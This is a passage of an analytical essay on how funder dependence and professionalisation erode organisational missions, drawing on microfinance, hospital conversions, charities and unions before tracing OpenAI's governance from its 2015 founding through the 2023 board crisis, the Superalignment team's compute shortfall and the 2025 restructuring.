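Unlike Mersland and Strøm, *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) found signs of drift among rapidly commercialising lenders, whose loans grew as their mix of clients changed. It covers 600 lenders in 84 countries in 2007. Both findings could be true, because a minority of lenders could be drifting fast while the industry as a whole isn't. Mersland and Strøm did not isolate the lenders that had turned from nonprofit to for-profit, and they called for rigorous studies of that group. Their sample consists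 of lenders that had sought a rating, mostly to attract outside funding, so it provides little evidence about lenders that had no such need.

### Hospitals under new owners

American hospitals offer a more direct test, because many changed owners and the government records what happened to their patients. In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a study of 237 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit. They used records from 2002 to 2010 and matched each hospital with up to three similar ones that stayed nonprofit, as Times Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016) describes.

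The converted hospitals' profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 at the others. Death rates and the other measures of quality did not get worse, and the proportion of poor, disabled or minority patients did not fall. In Harvard's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha concluded that the distinction between for-profit and nonprofit is "a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care.

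That goes too far, because free care for people who can't pay is a large part of what a charitable hospital is for, and the researchers had no reliable measure of it. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that they could not rule out a fall in free care. Their data also came from Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65, so they provide little information about the uninsured.

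Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, studied a different kind of owner, private equity firms, which typically load the hospitals they buy with debt and sell them within three to seven years. The study compared about 662,000 Medicare stays at 51 hospitals that such firms had bought with 4.2 million stays at 259 matched hospitals. It covered up to three years before and after each purchase.

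Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the other hospitals from the change at the purchased ones, which removes trends that affected both. For example, infections after surgery rose from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays at the purchased hospitals and fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the others, a difference of 10.8 + 4.9 = 15.7 per 10,000. But surgical stays were few enough that the increase could have been due to chance.

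The overall result was more certain. Complications acquired in hospital rose by 25 per cent, or 4.6 per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27 per cent. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38 per cent, even though the hospitals inserted 16 per cent fewer lines. The patients were also slightly younger and less poor than before, so one would expect fewer complications.

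The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kannan and colleagues also found no difference in deaths within 30 days of discharge, and if they had looked only at deaths, they too might have reported that new owners did no harm. Joynt's group might have found harm if it had counted falls and infections.

The studies also began with different hospitals. Those that Joynt's group followed had lower margins than their peers before they converted, and a buyer with capital and experienced managers may have rescued some of them. Kannan and colleagues included hospitals of any previous ownership other than private equity, so their result doesn't measure what happens when a charity becomes a business. Private equity firms also choose what to buy, so hidden differences between the hospitals could explain part of their result, as Kannan and colleagues acknowledge.

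Other studies of private equity have given mixed results. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that the death rate among heart-attack patients fell by 1.4 percentage points after private equity firms bought hospitals, with no significant change for four other conditions. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions.

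But Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that after 66 acquisitions, the hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12 per cent. A hospital can maintain its quality of care and still abandon part of its mission by treating fewer poor patients.

### How far this carries over to AI safety

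These studies show that commercial money does not always displace a mission. Most of the microlenders kept making small loans, and death rates did not rise at the converted hospitals. The type of owner probably matters too, since an owner who plans to sell within a few years has less reason to care about harm that shows up later. But none of these studies compares types of owner while holding everything else equal.

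How easily a mission can be measured may also matter. Studies of conversions in the 1990s generally found higher death rates afterwards, and The Incidental Economist quotes Joynt's group pointing out that this was before national programmes began to publish hospitals' quality. Publication may have made new owners more careful, but other things also changed between the 1990s and the 2000s. Measurement was clearly not enough at the hospitals that private equity bought, where falls and infections rose even though Medicare was already tracking them and cutting payments to hospitals that did badly.

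Safety at an AI company is much harder to measure than any of this. The purchased hospitals started with about 18 complications per 10,000 stays, and detecting the increase took hundreds of thousands of stays. Suppose that a company releases ten models a year and that each has the same 18-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The average wait for the first disaster would be about 55 years. If carelessness raised the risk by 25 per cent, the average wait would fall to 44 years. Nobody could detect that change from the record of disasters in time for it to be useful.

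Outsiders therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as the number of tests a company runs or the length of its safety reports, and these have the same weakness as loan size. Everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, are common enough to count. But a company under commercial pressure might well reduce these failures, because customers notice them, while spending less on preventing rare dangers that customers don't notice.

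More encouragingly, lower lending costs did more to keep microlenders' loans small than lower profits did, and cheaper safety work might help AI companies in the same way. If a thorough test takes two days instead of two months, a company needs much less commitment to keep running it. This doesn't apply to safety measures that can't be made cheap, such as withholding a profitable model, which will always cost about as much as the model would have earned.

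### What to expect from a dependent company

If dependence is shaping a company's decisions, early donors should lose influence over its policies once it has spent their money, however much they gave, while an investor it is still courting may gain influence before paying anything. Concessions should be most common when the company is short of cash or computing power and only one or two suppliers could provide it. They should also reflect what the particular funder wants, so a funder that insisted on safety, and that the company could not replace, should make the company more careful.

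Adding more funders should help only if they want different things. A company that replaces one profit-seeking investor with twenty has a much lower concentration index, but it may face just as much pressure to earn a return.

The strongest test comes when a company stops needing a funder. Suppose a company dropped a safety rule while it depended on one investor to stay in business, and now supports itself through sales. If it restores the rule, dependence is a good explanation for why the company dropped it. If it doesn't, either its managers have come to agree with the investor, as in Emerson's cost reduction, or the investor was never the reason. Managers' statements from the time can help distinguish these two explanations, because people who give way under pressure tend to describe the concession as regrettable at first and only later as right.

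Refusing a funder is evidence against dependence only when the organisation loses something substantial by refusing. If a company turned down the only investor able to pay for its next model, and had to delay or shrink the model as a result, the theory's prediction would have been wrong.

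## Professional staff in charities and social movements

Even an organisation that doesn't depend on any one funder has to hire people. Founders often accept low pay and a low chance of success because they believe in the cause. As the organisation grows, it hires managers, lawyers and specialists who could do similar work elsewhere, and they gradually come to make most of its decisions. Michels expected such staff to protect their jobs even when this harmed the cause. Later studies of charities and protest movements found some of this, but also found career staff who kept a cause going when volunteers were hard to find.

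### Why people join

In a 1961 paper, the political scientists Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson sorted people's incentives to work for an organisation into three kinds. Material incentives are rewards worth money, such as wages. Solidary incentives come from associating with other members, and include friendship and status. Purposive incentives come from advancing the organisation's aims, and include the satisfaction of helping to end a disease.

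Most people respond to all three, but organisations differ in which they mainly rely on, and this affects how easily their leaders can change the organisation's aim. Employees who came for the wages will mostly accept a new aim if the wages continue, but those who came for the old aim may revolt or leave.

Growth can reduce the share of staff who joined for the mission even if nobody's motives change. Suppose 80 of a laboratory's first 100 employees joined mainly for its mission. The laboratory then grows to 800 people, and 30 per cent of the 700 newcomers joined for the mission. The total who joined for the mission is now 80 + 210 = 290, or 36 per cent of the staff, down from 80 per cent.

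Low pay acts as a filter on applicants' motives. Someone who applies to a laboratory that pays half of what its rivals do probably cares about the mission, but managers can infer little about applicants' motives once the laboratory pays more than its rivals. Well-paid employees can care as much as the founders did, but managers who want such people now have to look for them.

Departures can speed up the erosion of a mission, because the people most attached to it have the most reason to leave after a compromise, and the next compromise then meets less resistance. Employees who would lose valuable shares by leaving may stay, but they then have a reason to keep quiet.

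### Two charities that changed their goals

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and thousands of volunteers raised money for it through the March of Dimes. Jonas Salk's vaccine came into use in 1955. American polio cases fell from 35,000 in 1953 to 5,600 in 1957, according to VCU Libraries. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how the foundation's success eventually raised the question of what the volunteers should do once they had finished the job.

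For *The Volunteers* (1957), the Columbia University sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers before the foundation had settled on a new goal. He predicted that it would adapt, because the volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against one disease. Many of them valued working with their neighbours, a solidary incentive, and that work could continue under another cause.

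The foundation adapted, though its choice of cause was far from obvious. In an oral history at Columbia University, someone who knew the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, recalls that in April 1955 O'Connor called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said the foundation was considering it. The speaker had urged him to take it up, and never learned why the foundation chose arthritis and birth defects instead.

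This was not erosion, because the foundation had largely achieved its original goal. But its leaders, fundraising and volunteer network outlasted that goal, and the leaders chose a new one. Sills's evidence is mainly about volunteers, so we can't tell from it how far the paid staff's interest in keeping their jobs influenced that choice.

The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) changed its goal without achieving it. Nine of the twelve founders of the original London association belonged to Protestant churches outside the Church of England, according to *Will Y Recover Its Gospel*, a 1957 editorial in Christianity Today. The founders wanted to win young men to a personal faith. Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton's 1963 study traced how the American YMCA moved from evangelism to general services such as gymnasiums and classes. Formal religious programmes were already declining between 1860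 and 1900, while members argued over how much physical training belonged in a Christian association. The American YMCA also relaxed its rules reserving full membership for people from evangelical churches.

Zald and Denton gave four reasons why the YMCA changed easily. It depended on paying customers. Its federal structure let local associations try different things. Its paid managers, called secretaries, had no strong ideology of their own and depended on local boards. And its official aim of developing character was broad enough to justify almost any programme.

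The buildings show how these reasons worked together. New York's 23rd Street YMCA had a gymnasium, a bowling alley, a library of 20,000 volumes and a hall for 1,500 people. The building cost the equivalent of $15 million in 2021 money, according to *YMCA and the Development of Informal and Youth Work Education* (2024). An association with such a building needed a steady income, and young men were probably more willing to pay for a gymnasium than for a prayer meeting. A secretary could justify offering them more gymnastics by saying that it built character.

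By its founders' standards, the YMCA's mission eroded. But the secretaries are a poor example of professional standards displacing a founder's goals, because they had few standards of their own. A secretary who had firm views about what a YMCA must never give up, and who could easily find another job, would have been better able to resist the customers and the board.

### Protest movements with paid staff

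In the 1970s, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that professional activists with outside money were responsible for much of the protest of the 1960s. In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this claim on the American civil rights movement. They combined newspaper data on protests with data on grants from foundations and other wealthy donors.

The lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2014) summarise the results. The protests came before the money, so professionals had not started the movement. Donors mostly chose moderate groups, especially after the mid-1960s, and their money pushed those groups to become still more moderate. But some grants went to known militants, apparently to support them, and the money did not seem to divert the movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda. Funding fell after 1973, when the disruption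 had already declined.

Jenkins and Eckert found that money affected particular organisations, but they did not find that it had tamed the movement as a whole. Herbert Haines had shown in 1984 that moderate groups received some of their income because the radicals' militancy made donors more willing to fund them.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward had gone further in 1977, arguing that poor people win concessions through disruption and that building organisations makes them less disruptive. Scholars argued over this in the 1980s and, according to the Wisconsin slides, broadly concluded that organisations do have this effect but sometimes help groups win.

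In a 1988 study, Suzanne Staggenborg followed several organisations in the American abortion rights movement over time and distinguished entrepreneurs, who start organisations, from professionals, who make careers of running them. The professionals tended to introduce formal membership lists, voting rules and governing structures. This made the organisations more stable in bad conditions and better able to work in coalitions. It also moved them towards conventional tactics.

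The best-known case is NARAL, a national abortion rights group. The Supreme Court made abortion a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and supporters then became harder to mobilise. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* reports that NARAL became more professional and formal, which helped it survive, lobby and litigate. Local activists meanwhile protected clinics and escorted women into them. Professional staff don't fully explain the movement's survival, because attacks by its opponents also brought in supporters.

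NARAL kept its goal but changed its methods. That had a drawback too, since *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) associates professionalisation in this movement with less innovation in tactics and strategy. This would do more harm to a mission that depends on unconventional acts. A company's safety staff could still care about catastrophic risks and write better reports every year, but stop trying to block launches because respected professionals don't behave that way.

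Paid staff did not always drive out volunteers. Kleidman (1994) reviewed research on several movements and found three patterns in the results. Professionals had inhibited or eroded volunteer activism in only one of them.

### Why organisations in one field come to look alike

Career staff move between employers and take their methods with them, which is one reason organisations in a field grow more similar. Weber thought that competition pushed organisations towards bureaucracy because it was efficient. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000), a reprint of a 1983 article, argues that the pressure now comes mainly from governments and the professions. It describes three processes that make organisations more alike.

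- **Coercive:** governments, or organisations that control a needed resource, demand a particular structure.
- **Mimetic:** managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems successful.
- **Normative:** people with the same training and professional networks solve problems in the same way wherever they work.

Up to the First World War, the YMCA used its New York building as the blueprint for all but a few of about a thousand others.

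DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to resemble each other more where their goals are vague and their technology is poorly understood. Both conditions apply to AI safety, so companies' safety frameworks are likely to converge whether or not they reduce risk. A useful test could spread quickly this way, but so could a weakened promise if a respected company made it seem normal.

Resemblance alone doesn't prove copying. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers treated resemblance as the cause of a practice's spread, when it is at most a possible result. Two companies may have found the same good answer independently. If one copied the other, we should see the same arbitrary details in both frameworks, such as an odd threshold or an omission.

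### Policies kept for show

Organisations also adopt structures because outsiders expect them. John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that laws, public opinion and professional training establish which departments and procedures a proper organisation should have. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and is more likely to survive, even if they do not improve its work. In one of the paper's examples, organisations adopt safety professions and programmes once these are established in law and public opinion.

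Following such procedures closely can be expensive, but openly dropping them would lose the organisation its support. Meyer and Rowan describe how an organisation can avoid both problems by keeping formal policies for outsiders to see while its staff do their daily work without regard to them. Sociologists call this decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely and rely on "confidence and good faith" instead. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write the policy may believe in it while those who build the product may rarely think about it.

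Employees in a decoupled organisation hardly follow its rules, unlike Merton's officials, who followed rules too literally. Suppose a company requires a committee to review every model before release. If the policy is decoupled from practice, the sales team promises customers a launch date before the committee has met, and the committee approves the model in time for that date. An outsider couldn't tell from the policy whether the committee can really stop a launch.

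Decoupling can also protect a mission. For example, a clinic might write the business plan a donor expects but keep treating patients as before. And decoupling isn't erosion if a review committee never had any influence.

### Missions that revived

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that movement organisations do not have to become conservative and oligarchic. They held that, depending on conditions, such organisations could decline, split, merge, or become more radical or more democratic. Contrary to Michels, they proposed that when leaders are more radical than members, the members' apathy leaves the leaders free to make the organisation more radical.

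A later test came from American trade unions, many of which had settled into "servicing" (negotiating contracts and handling members' grievances) and did little to recruit new workers. In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman (2000) studied 14 union locals, or branches, in northern California and interviewed 29 organisers and officials. They compared locals that had changed their goals and tactics with others that had changed little. The locals belonged to three national unions, all of which were then promoting more aggressive recruitment.

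Voss and Sherman looked at what the locals did with their resources, such as the ratio of staff who organised new workers to staff who serviced contracts. They also looked at training and at the use of unconventional tactics, including public campaigns against companies and alliances with community groups. Most of the locals failed to change. Members expected the usual services and were wary of civil disobedience, and many staff feared for their power or their jobs. But about a third of the locals did change, and Voss (2013), in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, reports that these had three conditions in common:

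- a crisis that brought in new leaders, through an election or through intervention by the national union
- staff with experience in other social movements, who saw labour's decline as a reason to change
- support from the national union, including money and trained organisers

For a local union to change, three things had to occur together: a crisis that created an opening, new leaders with different ideas, and the means to carry those ideas out. In some local unions, the national union took control and installed leaders committed to organising.

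Like the printers' union, the locals that changed are exceptions to Michels's iron law. The evidence for the three conditions is weaker, because only about five of the 14 locals changed, and all three national unions already wanted change. *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization* (2018) later added internal democracy and militancy to the conditions, partly on the basis of its authors' own experience. Its emphasis on democracy is hard to reconcile with the locals where the national union imposed the change.

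The people who revived the locals were often professionals. In every fully transformed local, at least half of the staff came from outside the ordinary membership, and almost all of these outsiders had worked in other movements. So hiring career staff can make an organisation more radical if they are career activists. Formal administration needn't prevent this either. Clark and Whitehead (2016), in *Evolution of administrative practices in American unions*, found that national unions adopted more formal and systematic practices over the two decades from 1990, during which these locals were revived.

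The legal setting may matter as well. Dimick argues in *Revitalizing Union Democracy* that oligarchy in American unions depends on the country's labour law and is not inevitable. If so, changing the law could make unions somewhat less oligarchic without waiting for a crisis.

### What to expect from professional staff

If professionalisation is eroding a company's safety mission, we would expect its staff to change before its policies do. Recruitment would put more weight on pay and prestige, and early employees would make up a disproportionate share of those who resign over safety. Safety staff would move towards methods that their colleagues readily accept, such as reports and industry standards, and would less often use their power to stop a release. Safety frameworks would become more alike across companies, including in what they leave out. If companies also fail to follow these frameworks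 in practice, bad test results would rarely change launch dates.

The union study also suggests that a scandal alone would not be enough to restore a company's lost mission. The company would need new leaders who had learned their priorities elsewhere, and an owner or governing body willing to fund the change. If a company restored its old priorities after a scandal without either, that would be evidence against Voss and Sherman's conditions.

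But a strong safety profession could instead protect the mission. Its members would answer to colleagues outside the company as well as to their managers, much as hospital doctors do. The standards could survive the founders' departure because their successors would have learned the same ones. For this to work, the profession would need some way to punish members who gave in to pressure from their employers, and members would need other jobs to go to. AI safety researchers have nothing like a medical licence to lose, and their best-paying employers are often the companies they are supposed to restrain.

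If professional norms are protecting the safety mission, safety staff at rival companies should object to the same practices, even when objecting hurts their own employer. A company that overrules them should find it harder to hire replacements. When a head of safety who has blocked a launch leaves, the successor should block the next launch with the same fault. If the successor approves it, the earlier decision to block probably came from one person's convictions rather than from professional norms.

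A company could hire more safety staff under either prediction, so hiring alone doesn't show which is right. It would help to know what the staff can do with an unwelcome result. Suppose a company has increased its safety team from 20 people to 100, and the team finds a serious fault a week before launch. If the profession is strong, the company will probably delay the launch, and the team should be able to say so publicly if it doesn't. If the team is there mainly for show, the company will probably launch on time and mention the fault in its safety report.

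## OpenAI from its founding to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, came to rely on one company for most of its money and computing power, and grew from about 100 employees in early 2019 to 770 in late 2023. Goal displacement could therefore have happened by any of the three routes. OpenAI put its promises in writing, so outsiders can date each one and trace what happened to it.

### The promises of 2015 and 2018

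In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would try to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business, had pledged $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. They said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

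This promise was mostly about money. The founders argued that a laboratory without investors could concentrate on doing good, but they said little about what it would give up for safety. The press release did include one sentence saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", as reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

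OpenAI's 2018 Charter was more specific. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also made an unusual commitment that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

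OpenAI made an unusual promise to help a competitor win, but it kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. It also left the details to later agreements. It could therefore keep competing indefinitely without clearly breaking its word. It has never invoked the clause, and a set of principles it issued in 2026 omits the promise, according to Euronews (2026).

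In the Charter, OpenAI also signalled a change in funding, saying it expected to need "substantial resources". It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it was setting up a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

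The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

These restrictions probably put some investors off, but the cap did little to reduce commercial pressure, because it only affected who would receive any returns above the limit. An investor whose shares had risen fivefold would want more revenue just as much with a 100-fold cap as without one.

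OpenAI also wrote in 2019 that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. ChatGPT came out less than four years later, and by then products were central to the business. OpenAI had presented the 2019 position as its current view, so the change did not break a promise.

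Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Fortune (2023) reported that by November 2023 it had put in more than $13 billion and owned 49 per cent of the company. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models, built those models into its office software and sold access to them through Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft had no director on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI would have had great difficulty replacing it.

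By 2023 there were signs that the formal controls did not always work. Shivon Zilis, a former director, has testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think that model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful.

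### Why the board dismissed Altman

On paper, the nonprofit's board had the powers it needed to protect the safety mission. It governed all of OpenAI's activities and could dismiss the chief executive, and its independent directors held no shares. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman. The board said in an announcement that day (OpenAI, 2023) that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made its job harder.

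The four directors who remained after the dismissal were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

The board gave no examples at the time. More detail came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", and had earlier said that the resulting document was 52 pages long (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner said there was no single cause; the board was worried about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified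 that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Futurism, *Under Oath*).

Altman denied being dishonest, and some of these witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Sutskever and Murati had left to start rival AI companies, and Zilis worked for Musk. But Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose a lot if his testimony harmed the company.

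WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a loss of trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the board's decision. The investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached these conclusions.

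The two accounts are compatible, because directors who doubt what the chief executive tells them can't be sure they would hear about a dangerous model, even if they have no complaint about the current ones. But the dismissal was mainly a test of whether the board could control the company, not a decision to sacrifice revenue for safety.

### How the decision was reversed

The board lost control within five days. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that the sale was almost certain to collapse unless Altman returned. The South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would.

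Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. According to PYMNTS, the signatories said that Microsoft had promised each of them a job. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among them. Shontell understood that one of the investment firms had helped draft the letter.

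Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to resign believable, because nearly all of them could move together. Without the offer, anyone who resigned would have risked a period without pay and perhaps without colleagues worth working with. The board could not replace 97 per cent of its staff, so if it had held out, it might have kept control of a company with almost no employees.

The share sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but they had other reasons too. The board had not explained itself to them. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati, who had complained to the board about Altman, feared the company would fall apart. We can't tell how many people would have signed if they had owned no shares.

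On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman returned to the board in March 2024 with three new directors who had mostly run large organisations. Campbell testified that she worried about the new members' lack of safety experience, according to Piedmont Exedra.

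During the crisis, the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. In 2019 OpenAI had said that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a competitive race, even if its investors got nothing. These talks are the closest it is known to have come to such a merger, although the directors seem to have been looking for a way out of the crisis.

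### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never got close to the promised 20 per cent, according to about six people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

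One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total could shrink as the company bought more. On the loosest reading, even 1 or 2 per cent in the first year was consistent with the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team before that year was over, so the team never received the larger share.

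Sutskever's departure was announced in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote in public posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other parts of the company.

Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasise testing the models OpenAI was building more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety teams, and that all three companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the company. Critics answered that a separate team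 is better placed to get resources and a say in decisions.

Reasonable researchers disagree about whether testing or theory is more useful, but a change of research strategy doesn't explain why managers had been refusing the team computing power while the promise still stood. Many of the specialists also left instead of joining other teams across the company. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including the cofounder John Schulman, had left by August 2024. At the end of the year OpenAI dissolved another team, which had studied how to prepare for AGI. Campbell, a member of that team, left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her continue this work.

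Whether this was erosion depends partly on when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. That is consistent with erosion. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If so, the 20 per cent was an official goal that never became an operative one, and the team had few resources to lose.

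### Agreements that kept former employees quiet

Outsiders might have heard more about such disputes if people leaving OpenAI had been free to talk. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that the company made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from admitting that it existed.

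Altman said that he had not known about the provision on taking back shares, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. The company began removing it from its exit paperwork, and Altman invited former employees who were worried about an agreement they had signed to contact him and have it changed.

OpenAI reversed this policy quickly once it became public, so the policy is weak evidence of a lasting change in priorities. But the agreements make the earlier record harder to interpret. A safety researcher who left in 2022 without complaint may have had no concerns, or may have kept quiet to protect a large part of their savings, even if OpenAI would never have carried out the threat.

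### The restructuring of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October. Under Delaware law, her office represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI is based.

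In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had already dropped its first plan. The two attorneys general had pressed OpenAI to change it, and OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

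OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of it, and Microsoft received 27 per cent (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation can acquire more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

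Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. Suppose, to simplify, that the old caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but gets 26 per cent, or $130 billion, under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but gets $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the extra shares bring. The new rules leave the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse off if AGI produces the kind of wealth the founders designed the cap for.

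David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and again in 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer asked whether a lack of money had kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered only that it could have had more money. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had hired an independent financial adviser to analyse the 2025 deal and did not object to it.

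In return for letting the deal go ahead, the two states obtained a list of commitments. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware announcement contain these:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
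- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up its sole right to appoint directors.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The second condition is much stronger than the balancing the law requires of public benefit corporations. A director who delayed a dangerous model at great expense would be following the company's own legal documents.

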